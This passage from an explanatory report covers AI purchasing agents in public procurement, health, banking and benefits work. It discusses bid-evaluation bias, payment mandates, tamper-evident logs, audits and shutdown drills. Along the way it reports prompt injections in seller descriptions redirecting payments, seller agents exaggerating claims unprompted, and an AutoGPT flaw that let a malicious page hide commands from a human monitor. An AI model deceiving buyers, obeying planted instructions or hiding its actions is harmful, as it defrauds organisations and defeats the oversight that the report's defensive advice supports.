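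The test is slow because planted errors have to be rare, or reviewers will be more alert than usual. If one prompt in 50 contains a planted error, testing a clerk on 30 errors takes 1,500 prompts, or 75 working days at 20 prompts a day. If the clerk catches 27 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for the clerk's true catch rate is still about 73% to 98%. Several clerks could share the test, but one who approves everything may go unnoticed in the average.

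If reviewers catch too few errors, the office can improve the approval prompts, show fewer of them or rotate staff between tasks, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. It then has to repeat the test, because a display may make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate. Until reviewers catch enough errors, the agent can fill the basket and the clerk can check and place the order independently.

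## What changes in procurement and other sensitive work

A clerk buying chairs for a private office does the job well if suitable chairs arrive on time at a fair price. A public buyer must also treat every supplier fairly, keep bids confidential and record why it chose the winning bid. An agent may breach these duties weeks before it fills a basket, so checking the basket can't show whether it met them.

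### What makes work sensitive

Work is sensitive when an error or leak can cause serious loss, breach a legal duty or harm a third party. Four features make this likely:

1. **Duties to third parties.** The organisation owes something to people who didn't choose the agent, such as bidders, patients or benefit claimants.
2. **Confidential data.** The agent has to read information that others supplied on the understanding that it would stay private.
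3. **Losses that nobody can undo.** A supplier can't forget a rival's price, and a tenant evicted after a missed payment may not get the flat back.
4. **Decisions that someone must justify later.** A court, an auditor or a losing bidder can demand the reasons.

In procurement and other sensitive work, an agent can reach the correct result and still fail because of how it got there. If it picks the best bid after showing that bidder a rival's price, the buyer may have to repeat the competition. Sensitive fields also include low-stakes tasks, such as looking up chair prices in a public catalogue, which is no more dangerous in a ministry than in a private office.

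### What public buyers owe to bidders

The main duties are similar in US federal law, the UK's Procurement Act 2023 and the European Union's 2014 directive on public procurement.

| Duty | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Agencies must evaluate bids solely on the factors named in the invitation to bid | Buyers must treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies otherwise | Buyers must treat suppliers equally and without discrimination |
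| Confidentiality of bids | Officials and advisers may not knowingly disclose bid information before the award | Buyers may withhold sensitive commercial information, and general confidentiality law also protects it | Buyers must keep bids confidential and may not examine them before the deadline |
| Conflicts of interest | Federal employees may not take part in matters that affect their own finances | Buyers must identify conflicts, reduce their effect and keep an assessment of them | Buyers must prevent, identify and remedy conflicts |
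| Recorded reasons | A losing bidder can request a summary of the reasons for the award | Buyers must keep records that explain their material decisions | Buyers must report in writing why the winning bid won |

The full tender rules apply only to larger contracts. A $6,000 order for chairs is far below the usual thresholds in all three systems, and US federal buyers can generally spend up to $15,000 without seeking competing quotes. A private company owes its suppliers much less than a public buyer does, though its contracts and confidentiality agreements may create similar duties.

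Lawmakers wrote conflict-of-interest rules with people in mind. An agent owns no shares, but the company that runs it may want the contract the agent is helping to award. If a ministry used Google's agent to compare bids for office software and Google was a bidder, the ministry would have a conflict to assess even if every official involved was impartial.

### From market research to payment

An agent could help at every stage of a purchase, but what can go wrong changes from one to the next.

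| Stage | What an agent could do | What could go wrong | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market research | List possible suppliers and their public prices | It leaves out suppliers whose websites block agents | Equal treatment |
| Specification | Draft the requirements | It copies features that only one supplier's chair has | Equal treatment |
| Inviting bids | Publish the invitation and answer questions | It gives one supplier an answer that the others don't get | Equal treatment, confidentiality |
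| Evaluation | Extract prices, check requirements and suggest scores | It obeys hidden text in a bid, or favours the bid it reads first | Equal treatment, confidentiality, conflicts of interest |
| Award | Draft the decision and the letters to bidders | It gives plausible reasons that didn't determine the choice | Recorded reasons |
| Ordering | Turn the contract into purchase orders | It orders the wrong quantity or departs from the agreed terms | Equal treatment, public money |
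| Payment | Compare the invoice with the order | It pays a false invoice or a fraudster's bank account | Public money, conflicts of interest |

Errors in the specification are easy to overlook. All three legal systems limit when a buyer may write requirements around one company's product. An agent that drafts from the first detailed product page it finds could write such requirements without naming the brand, for example by requiring a seat exactly 47.5 centimetres wide.

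Bid evaluation is the most dangerous stage of procurement for a browser agent. The bids are confidential, and each comes from a company that gains if the agent favours it. The agent doesn't need the web to read them, so the buyer can run it on a system with no internet access, email or signed-in sessions. Hidden text in a bid could still distort a score, but it couldn't make the agent leak a rival's bid. The buyer also needs a contract that allows the AI provider to process the bids and requires it to keep them confidential.

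Bias can distort a score, as hidden text can. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) finds that leading models are open to bias when they select from large pools of candidates, in tasks modelled on recruitment and online shopping. A buyer can test for one such bias by having the agent score the same bids in different orders. With three bids, the buyer can test all six orders. If the winner changes with the order, any written reasons that mention only price and quality are incomplete, and a person should score the bids independently.

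Ordering is easier to delegate because someone has already made the decision. *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which an agent calculates quantities from stock levels, forecasts and delivery times, then drafts purchase orders. A person reviews and approves them.

### Listing order and labels

Experiments on shopping agents show how much a choice can depend on things that a public buyer may not take into account. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers had three models choose products in a mock online shop. They randomised each product's position and labels and varied its price, rating and number of reviews to measure how each affected the choices. Each model made between 3,756 and 3,953 choices.

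Position strongly affected which products were chosen. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. The effects of labels were just as uneven. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the table shows how gaining an advantage changed that rate and how much more the seller could then charge without losing sales.

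| Model | Chosen with a "sponsored" label | Chosen with an "Overall Pick" label | Price rise offset by "Overall Pick" | Price rise offset by moving from the second row to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 92% | About 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 65% | About 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 138% | 17% |

The price figures come from a statistical model in which each product has a score. A label adds an amount *a* to the score, and a higher price lowers it by *b* times the logarithm of the price. The label therefore offsets a price increase by a factor of

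*e*^(*a*/*b*)

For Claude Sonnet 4, *a* was 1.060 for "Overall Pick" and *b* was 1.623, which gives a factor of 1.92. If the same figures held for office chairs, a chair with the label would sell as well at $288 as the same chair without it at $150. The experiment used ordinary consumer goods, so the factor for office chairs could be quite different.

A sponsored label slightly reduced a product's chance of being chosen, which suggests that the models discounted advertising. Sponsorship can still help a product, because it often buys a better position. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and weakened the effect of the endorsement.

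### How sellers can influence an agent

Sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions to appeal to buying agents. In a separate test, the same researchers had a model do this for one product's description, without inventing features. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in 75% of the combinations of product and model, but in others the gain was large, up to 23.6 percentage points of market share for a phone cover. A seller can try many descriptions and keep the one that works.

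Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase a single marketing sentence can offset when a model chooses between products. They offered models two closely matched products, added a claim such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the claims and framings looked equally effective, as models chose the product with the claim or framing at least 95% of the time. But the price premium they offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $2.40 to about $32 on a $150 chair. Most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Some of these claims contain real information, so responding to them isn't always a mistake.

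Seller agents may start exaggerating even if nobody asks them to. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote descriptions of data services, and buying agents chose services using only those descriptions. The sellers' instructions did not mention rivals or honesty. All five models tested as sellers eventually wrote descriptions advertising data that the service returned for fewer than half of the requests. A buyer can protect itself by requiring evidence, such as a test certificate or a sample chair, and scoring only the claims that the evidence supports.

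Outright deception works much better on some models than on others. The Microsoft study *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses added fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

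### First offers and bargaining

In Magentic Marketplace, every model acting as a customer's agent chose the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 showed the least bias when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. A supplier could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from making a better offer.

Some agents also did worse when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more options contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early proposal from one of them.

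In formal tendering, a fast reply earns no advantage if the buyer opens no bid until the deadline has passed. The agent may still favour whichever bid it reads first, so the buyer also has to vary the reading order. An office buying chairs can set a deadline for quotes and wait until it passes to read them, even though no law requires it.

A first offer can also influence the price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents on the other side of the market set their opening offers close to the first one, although nothing required them to. An agent that asks a supplier for a price before looking up typical prices may start negotiating from a number that suits the supplier.

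The choice of model can affect how buyers and sellers divide the gain from a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining and found that buyers received 52.7% to 91.4% of the total gain with Alibaba's Qwen models, and 44.3% to 53.9% with Google's Gemini models. The split was easier to predict from the model's provider than from how capable the model was.

In an experiment with real goods, the more capable model got better prices. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings with each other for a week without approving individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets run only for research, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45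 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12.

People represented by Haiku didn't notice that they got poorer deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after adjusting for asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the amounts are a poor guide to commercial purchasing. But if people can't tell that they got a poor deal, a clerk's satisfaction is weak evidence of a good price. The office should compare prices with past orders or independent quotes.

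### Whether newer models still show these effects

The detailed figures on labels and first proposals come from models that their makers have since replaced. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, from the *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* project, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. It reports the same pattern, with position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large advantage for endorsed ones.

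Position bias seems to depend partly on how much computation the agent uses. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. The agents also searched more widely than human shoppers but were least likely to open listings in the middle of the page. Bansal and colleagues had already found that the leading models of 2025 chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list, although the same models strongly preferred the first proposal.

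Newer models therefore still show these effects, though their size varies with the model, the setting and the shop's layout. An update can also change which products an agent picks. An office should shuffle its own suppliers' offers and rerun the comparison whenever the model or its effort setting changes. The result on first proposals dates from October 2025, and the test should be repeated with current models.

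### Purchase controls

Organisations had ways to limit bad purchases long before AI agents. Each control stops some errors in the chair order and misses others.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A spending cap of $6,500 | An order for 400 chairs | The more expensive of two offers below the cap |
| A list of approved suppliers | A purchase from a fake shop | Unfair preference for one approved supplier |
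| Separate requester and approver | An order that only the clerk, or the clerk's agent, has seen | A bad order that looks reasonable to both people |
| A signed payment mandate | A basket that changes after approval | A poor choice that the approver has signed |

Agents stay within spending caps surprisingly well. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on delegated purchases of clothing and hotel stays. When a product cost 20% more than the user's stated limit, the models bought it in only 0.4% of cases. With neutral or permissive instructions, they bought an otherwise suitable product 91% to 99% of the time, whether it cost 12% or 90% of the limit. A generous cap may therefore lead to purchases that the office would rather review.

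The models were much worse at judging when they had enough information to buy. In 60% of the purchases they made on weak evidence, they had marked the evidence as missing or conflicting in their own output. They also bought 89% of products described as a poor match for the user's taste. Fifteen people judged how far they would let an agent go in these scenarios. Even when every condition was favourable, they did not allow an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements.

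Shimizu and colleagues added a separate check, using a cheaper model to assess only whether the product information answered the user's stated concern. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence and required about a quarter as many confirmation requests as asking every time. However, the test scenarios stated the evidence clearly, and nobody tried the check in a real shop.

The purchasing software or payment card should also enforce the cap. The cap has to apply to total spending over a period as well as to each order, or an agent could place ten orders of $6,000 each. Public buyers have another reason to watch for repeated orders, since they are not allowed to split a purchase to avoid tender rules.

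Rules on what an agent may buy can't ensure that it chooses well. In *Agentic Commerce World*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which ordinary software checks each purchase before it goes through. In one task, the buyer wanted the best quality available for up to $140. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a $91 item with a quality score of 82, although a $108 item scored 96. The software accepted the purchase because the agent was authorized to make it. Across ten models released in 2026, average scores on the main set of 200 tasks ranged from 65.9% to 85.6%.

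Requiring different people to request and approve a purchase guards against error and fraud, but agents can undo this protection unnoticed. If a clerk's agent drafts an order and a manager's agent approves it, no person has checked the order, even though two accounts were used. The manager should approve orders from an account that no agent can access.

Adding an AI manager is a weaker solution. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper in the company's office that lost money after staff talked it into selling goods below cost. Anthropic later gave it an AI manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* calls the results mixed.

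### Signed payment mandates

A shop usually assumes that whoever presses the buy button is the customer. When an agent presses it, the shop can't tell whether the customer wanted that purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, digital records of what the customer authorised. Each mandate carries a signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the record. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal.

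The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, links a checkout mandate, which covers what the user is buying, to a payment mandate, which covers paying for it. Each has a matching receipt, and the records can serve as evidence in a dispute. An unofficial guide, agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, explains that a checkout mandate has two stages:

- An open mandate states the user's goals and limits before there is a basket, such as 40 office chairs for at most $6,500.
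- A closed mandate authorises one final basket, such as 40 chairs of a particular model from a named supplier for $6,240.

The protocol also supports purchases while the user is away. This is convenient for routine purchases such as printer paper, but the agent can choose anything within the open mandate, including the more expensive of two acceptable offers. For sensitive purchases, a person should authorise the final basket. Even then, the signature proves only what that person approved, so if a false product page deceived them, the signed mandate will contain the mistake.

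Few offices can rely on mandates yet. In April 2026, Google's protocol moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in, but Lumar's *AP2* still classed adoption as early pilots in late July. Until a supplier accepts mandates, a payment card restricted to one supplier and one amount gives some of the same protection, though it doesn't limit how many chairs are in the basket.

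### Completing the chair order

With these controls, the office could buy its 40 chairs as follows:

1. The clerk requests 40 chairs, for at most $6,500 including delivery, by 18 December. An administrator restricts the agent to three approved suppliers.
2. The agent sends all three the same request with the same deadline. Nobody opens a quote before then, so the fastest supplier gains nothing.
3. An agent without access to accounts or the web extracts the terms of each quote. Ordinary software adds the delivery charges. One offer comes to $6,240 and another to $6,380, and the third supplier can't deliver until January.
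4. The agent compares the offers again in a different order and reaches the same result. The clerk checks the figures against the quotes, confirms the return terms and recommends the $6,240 offer as the cheapest that meets the deadline.
5. The manager reviews the recommendation and signs a closed mandate for that basket, price and delivery address.
6. At the checkout, the supplier's website adds a $120 assembly fee. The new total of $6,360 is within the cap but doesn't match the mandate, so the payment fails. The clerk removes the fee, and the original order goes through.
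7. A colleague counts the chairs on arrival and compares them with the order and the receipt.

The cap alone would have allowed both the assembly fee and the $6,380 offer. If the agent had accepted either, the office would have lost up to $140 and might never have noticed. The office also keeps the quotes, the comparison and the approval, which together explain the choice.

For a single order of chairs, a small office might sensibly skip the sealed quotes and let the manager approve a basket that the clerk has checked. Larger or repeated purchases justify more of these safeguards, because the office can set up the software checks once and reuse them.

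### Health, banking and benefits

Health work differs from purchasing mainly because a leaked diagnosis can affect someone for life, whereas a leaked supplier's price loses its value within months. Under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, a hospital generally needs a written contract with any company that handles patient records on its behalf. A browser agent sends what it reads to an outside company, so a nurse who installs a consumer extension and asks it to summarise a patient's record could cause a breach even if the summary is perfect and no attacker is involved.

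Banking already has a rule much like a closed mandate. The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires banks to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to a specific amount and payee. If an agent changes either one afterwards, the approval is no longer valid. The rule doesn't help a customer whose agent entered a fraudster's account from the start, unless the customer notices before approving.

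In benefits work, errors often harm the people least able to absorb them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments, and that the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence. An agent could collect documents for a caseworker or point out a missing payslip. But a caseworker who has read the evidence should make the decision about payments, because if the agent misreads a claimant's income and payments stop, the family may go without food until the error is corrected.

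## Logs and audits that can show what an agent did

If a family's benefits stop because a payslip was misread, the caseworker has to find out whether the agent or a person misread it. An action log can show this because it is a time-stamped record of what the agent saw, did and was authorised to do. In an audit, someone other than the agent's operator checks the agent's records and behaviour against stated requirements, which can reveal such mistakes before anyone complains.

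### What a log has to contain

An investigator needs to know who asked for the task, what that person authorised, what the agent saw, what it did, who approved it, and whether anyone has since altered the record. The log needs separate fields for each of these. The table shows a sample record for the step in the chair order where the supplier's $120 assembly fee made the payment fail.

| Question | Field | Entry |
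|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Requester and task | Clerk, on an office laptop; task 118, "Order 40 office chairs for at most $6,500, delivered by 18 December" |
| Who acted? | Agent | Purchasing agent 2; product version 4.1; model version 7.2 |
| What was authorised? | Limits in force at that moment | One supplier's website; 40 chairs of one model; $6,240 in total; the office's address; signed mandate 31 |
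| What did the agent see? | Page | Checkout page, saved copy 118-64: "Assembly $120. Total $6,360" |
| What did it do? | Action, time and result | 2 December 2026, 14:32:07 UTC: pressed "Pay now"; the payment software refused because the total did not match mandate 31 |
| Who approved? | Approver, time and exact content | Manager, 14:05:40 UTC: 40 chairs for $6,240; nobody approved $6,360 |
| Has anyone altered the record? | Sequence number and check codes | Record 64, with the codes of records 63 and 64 |

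This record describes a payment that never went through. A log of completed actions would omit it, and the office might not learn that this supplier adds fees at checkout. The saved page matters because the supplier could remove the fee from its website the next day. The approval field has to contain what the manager approved, because "yes" alone would not show whether the manager had seen $6,240 or $6,360.

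The task number connects this step to the earlier ones. If the agent chose the wrong supplier because it misread a delivery charge, the error is in the record of the comparison, which may have taken place a week before the order. The log also needs the model version for every step, because a product may pass some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's fallbacks do.

### Why ordinary logs fall short

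A website's log usually lists the account, the time, the internet address and the page requested. In a signed-in session, all of these point to the user. Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* confirms that the agent's browser traffic looks to a website's operator as if it came from the user's own device, even when the user is directing the agent from a phone.

The supplier's log would therefore show that the clerk ordered 400 chairs, whoever entered the number. The clerk could be blamed for the agent's mistake, or could blame the agent for their own typing error. Even when a website recognises an agent, the site's log doesn't show who gave the agent the task or what that person had authorised.

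OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that an employer's ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a file change or an attempted network connection, and leave investigators to work out why the agent did it and what the user wanted. Codex can therefore export the user's prompts, approval decisions, the results of each tool it used, and whether a network filter allowed or refused a connection.

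### Giving the agent its own identity

The simplest way to separate the agent's actions from the clerk's is to give the agent its own account with each supplier. The supplier's records then identify the agent, and the office can close the agent's account without locking out the clerk. The agent's account can also have narrower permissions than the clerk's. But some websites offer only one account per customer, and an agent account shared by ten clerks doesn't show which of them gave the instruction.

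Kim and colleagues distinguish between identities for the user, the agent and a single task. A task identity is short-lived, so its permissions can expire when the task ends. They consider it an open question which of the three should count as the author of an action. An office can avoid choosing by recording all three, as the sample record does.

An agent can also identify itself to a website. A name alone is weak evidence because any software can use it, so the website needs a signature it can check. Kim and colleagues describe several ways to verify an agent's identity, with or without a central registry. Without a common standard, companies issue and withdraw these credentials in incompatible ways that are hard to audit. Until suppliers can check such signatures, an office will depend mainly on separate accounts and its own log.

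### Making alterations visible

An employee who approved a bad order has a reason to edit the log, and so does an administrator who set a limit wrongly. Tamper-evident storage makes such changes detectable. One method uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a record and that changes if anyone alters even one character. The software calculates each new code from the latest record and the previous code:

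*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *r*ₙ is record number *n*, *h*ₙ is its code and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes 400 chairs to 40 in record 212, that record no longer matches its stored code. Replacing the code causes a mismatch at record 213, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate every code. To make this detectable, the office can send the latest code to an outside auditor every evening. An administrator could still alter that day's records before the code is sent, so busier offices should send codes more often.

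A hash can't show that a record was accurate when the software wrote it. Ordinary software should therefore write the log from the actions it carries out, and the agent should have no access to the stored records. Even an intact log can mislead people if the display is unsafe. Kim and colleagues describe a flaw in AutoGPT, an open-source agent, that let a malicious web page falsify the text shown to a person monitoring the agent. The false text could hide commands the agent had run.

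### Stated reasons are leads, not proof

Berschadski writes that Chrome's auto browse records its "exact logic" in a work log. This helps an employee stop a mistake while watching the agent. But a model's explanation is weaker evidence than a record of its actions, because the model can be wrong about what caused its choice, and a hijacked agent may give an innocent reason for a harmful action.

Explanations can still help an investigator decide what to check. If the agent wrote that a supplier's page contained a request for other companies' quotes, the investigator should examine the saved copy of that page.

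An investigator can also test the reason an agent gave for a choice. Suppose the agent reported choosing a chair for its price, but the chair also had an "Overall Pick" label. The investigator could repeat the comparison 20 times with the saved page and 20 times with the label removed. If the agent chose the chair 18 times with the label and only six times without it, the label influenced the choice, even though the agent didn't report it. This test requires both the saved page and the same model, so it may become impossible once the developer withdraws the model.

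### What current products record

Chrome's records are mainly for the employee using the browser, while OpenAI and Anthropic also let administrators of their larger business accounts export records. In the table below, the information about Chrome comes from Berschadski and from Cubbins (2026), in *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history tab*. The sources for OpenAI are its *Compliance API documentation* and the security company Enkrypt AI, and those for Anthropic are its *Compliance API* and Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*.

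| Record | What it contains | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's work log | The agent's account of its work | The employee, in the browser tab |
| Chrome's tagged history | Pages the agent opened in the background | The employee |
| Gemini history tab, in testing | Actions such as file downloads and password fills | The employee |
| OpenAI's compliance logs | Conversations, and Codex's prompts, responses and tool calls | Administrators of Enterprise and Edu accounts |
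| Anthropic's session transcripts | Prompts, responses and tool activity, including sessions of Claude in Chrome | Administrators of Enterprise accounts |
| Anthropic's audit export | A spreadsheet of account events, without chat content or Cowork activity | Account owners |

Chrome's history shows which pages the agent opened but not what it did there, so the Gemini tab would be an improvement. Google is also testing a "Who browsed" filter that separates the user's visits from Gemini's. Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is working on 3 new filters*, reported on 23 November that the filter had appeared in test versions of Chrome, but it did not work for him even after he switched on the experimental settings. Google had not announced a release date.

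Google gives administrators less detail. Google (2025) announced that use of Gemini in Chrome would count towards the Gemini usage reports in its administrator console. These reports can show that an employee used Gemini on a given day, but not which buttons auto browse clicked. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* describes a searchable log of actions such as generating and summarising content in Docs and Sheets. An office should run a test task to find out whether the log also records auto browse's clicks.

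With Anthropic's transcripts, the investigator comes closer to answering these questions. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, each record for Cowork and Claude Code contains a verified user ID, timestamps, the conversation and the content of tool calls. A separate stream of events from Cowork includes approval decisions, but Anthropic says this stream does not replace audit logging. An investigator may have to combine the records with the event stream to learn both what the agent did and who allowed it.

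These transcripts have gaps. Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, an FAQ page, says the system captures chats in Claude in Chrome only while the user is signed in with an Enterprise account. If an employee switches to a personal account, the employer gets no transcript. Customers on the cheaper Team plan can receive the event stream from Cowork, but only Enterprise customers can get the transcripts.

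Both companies' records can also disappear before anyone needs them. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days, and customers who want them for longer have to keep downloading them. For Cowork sessions on employees' computers, Anthropic's system returns at most the latest 30 days of records. If the clerk orders chairs on 2 December and the supplier sends a wrong invoice in mid-January, the office will have no log of the order unless it saved its own copy. The law may require the office to keep the records for much longer than 30 days.

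OpenAI describes its compliance logs as immutable, meaning that nobody can edit entries after OpenAI adds them. This protects OpenAI's copy, but customers have to protect the copies they download.

Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, can import records from ChatGPT Enterprise, but OpenAI's documentation lists only Relativity, a different product, as supporting its updated logs of conversation messages. An office that relies on Purview should check that the conversations still arrive in Purview. The import also doesn't record what the agent in Microsoft's Edge browser does, so the office should ask Microsoft which of that agent's actions administrators can export.

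Developers have repeatedly released agents before their audit logs were ready. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, as archived in March 2026, warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Anthropic told customers who needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work. OpenAI similarly said that Atlas sent nothing to its compliance logs. Logging added later may not cover earlier activity. Harmonic Security, which sells AI security products, advises customers to switch on Anthropic's Compliance API before they introduce Cowork, because its feed of account events doesn't include activity from before it was switched on.

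### Logs that nobody reads

Even a complete log can't prevent harm if people read it only after a complaint. In their 2026 survey, Kim and colleagues found that none of the three open-source web agents they examined, Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern, paired its logs with automated detection of suspicious behaviour. The finding doesn't cover Chrome or Claude. Anthropic's action classifier, for example, checks actions before they happen.

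TechWyse's *Google Brings Gemini-Powered Auto Browse and Shadow IT Detection to Chrome Enterprise* reports that Google has announced detection of anomalous agents for its business customers. It lists this among features aimed at AI tools that staff use without approval. A system could detect unapproved tools well and still miss an approved agent following a stranger's instructions.

Simple rules can detect some serious problems. The office's software could raise an alarm if an agent opens email during a price comparison, visits a website that isn't on its list or submits a form without a recorded approval. Kim and colleagues warn that fixed rules miss new kinds of attack, and that attackers can still evade adaptive detectors, which also cost more to run.

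False alarms are a problem for large employers. In the earlier example of 1,000 clerks, the employer has 20,000 runs a day, and 20 of them contain an attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would raise about 218 alarms a day, but only 18 would be real. Most of those 18 attacks might have failed anyway. The employer would need a second, quicker check to decide which alarms deserve a full investigation.

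### Carrying out an audit

An audit should start with a permissions review, which takes little effort and may reveal that the agent has access it doesn't need. The auditor lists every account, website and tool the agent can use, who approved each one, and which actions need a person's consent. Anthropic's Chrome extension shows the websites a user has approved and a history of permissions. The auditor should also check whether staff can choose the mode that skips all approvals.

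Settings with similar names may control different things. Anthropic's limits on network access in Cowork don't apply to Claude in Chrome, so an administrator who sets them may wrongly believe the browser is restricted too. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes three features administrators can control: the browser inside the Codex app, the use of websites through that browser or Chrome, and the use of other desktop applications. An auditor should try a forbidden action through each.

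Testing settings is also safer than relying on documentation. Google's administrator help page *Gemini in Chrome* states that auto browse isn't available to managed users, but Google Cloud has since made it available to eligible Workspace customers.

The next step is to test the organisation's own workflows with simulated attacks, because logs of real sessions may contain no attacks to show how the agent would respond. For the chair order, the auditor could repeat the pilot's test with a harmless planted instruction, this time on a copy of a supplier's website. Someone who doesn't know about the test should then examine the log. If the agent obeyed the instruction and this person can't tell from the log, the office needs to fix both the agent's handling of planted instructions and its logging.

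The next step is to plant errors to measure whether the people who approve the agent's work catch mistakes. The auditor should choose the errors and their timing, because a manager who wants the project to succeed may choose easy ones. The auditor then reads a random sample of real sessions, which can reveal ordinary faults that nobody thought to test for.

A shutdown drill follows. The auditor starts a long, harmless task and asks whoever is on duty to stop the agent, then measures the time until its last action. Several features of current products could cause a delay:

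- Google's administrator settings usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 8,640 actions in that time.
- In Cowork, changes to network access apply only to new sessions, so a running session keeps its old permissions.
- Cowork sessions in the cloud continue after the user closes the laptop.

The drill should include closing the agent's accounts on the suppliers' websites, because some websites leave existing sessions open after a password change.

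After each model change, the office should repeat the attack tests and planted errors and start a new sample of sessions. The developer may change the model without much notice, so software should compare the model version in each new record with the one the auditor tested. Changes to permissions can matter as much as changes to the model. OpenAI records changes to Codex's policies in the customer's audit logs, so an auditor can see whether someone loosened a limit after the last review.

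### How many sessions to read

If a fault affects a share *p* of sessions, the chance that a random sample of *n* sessions contains at least one instance is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a fault that affects 1% of sessions, 299 sessions give a 95% chance of including at least one instance (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95). Rarer faults need much larger samples:

| Share of sessions with the fault | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of at least one instance |
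|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of 299 sessions has only about a 26% chance of including a fault that affects one session in 1,000, so the auditor should still check every order, payment and message to an outsider.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor notices only 80% of faults, one that occurs in 1% of sessions will be noticed in only 0.8%, and the sample has to grow to 373 sessions. The office can estimate what share of faults the auditor notices by having someone else add a few sessions with known faults to the sample.

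A small office may need to read fewer sessions. If a clerk runs 400 sessions in a month and four contain the fault, reading 211 of them, more than half, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four. Reading 299 sessions at five minutes each takes about 25 hours and costs about $1,000 at the clerk's rate of $40 an hour. The agent saves only $11.33 per price comparison, so the office would need 88 comparisons to pay for that audit. For low-stakes tasks, a sample of 29 or 59 may be more sensible.

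The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list of sessions. If employees sometimes use personal accounts, those sessions may be missing from the list, and they may also be the riskiest. Comparing the log with records that the agent's operator doesn't control, such as suppliers' order histories and card statements, can reveal purchases with no matching session.

### Full records and privacy

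A log that keeps every page the agent reads will contain much of what the office wants to protect. A nurse's agent would log patients' diagnoses. A public buyer's agent would log every supplier's confidential bid, so one theft of that log could do more harm than any single hijacking of the agent. Kim and colleagues note that more detailed logs improve detection but expose more private data, and that researchers have hardly studied how to protect the logs of long-running agents.

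The log also records the people who use the agent, so it can show how quickly a manager approves orders and what an employee typed into a chat. In ChatGPT's business accounts, an employee can lock a chat with a PIN, but authorised administrators can still read it through the compliance logs. Employers should tell staff this before an audit begins and say whether they will use the records to judge performance.

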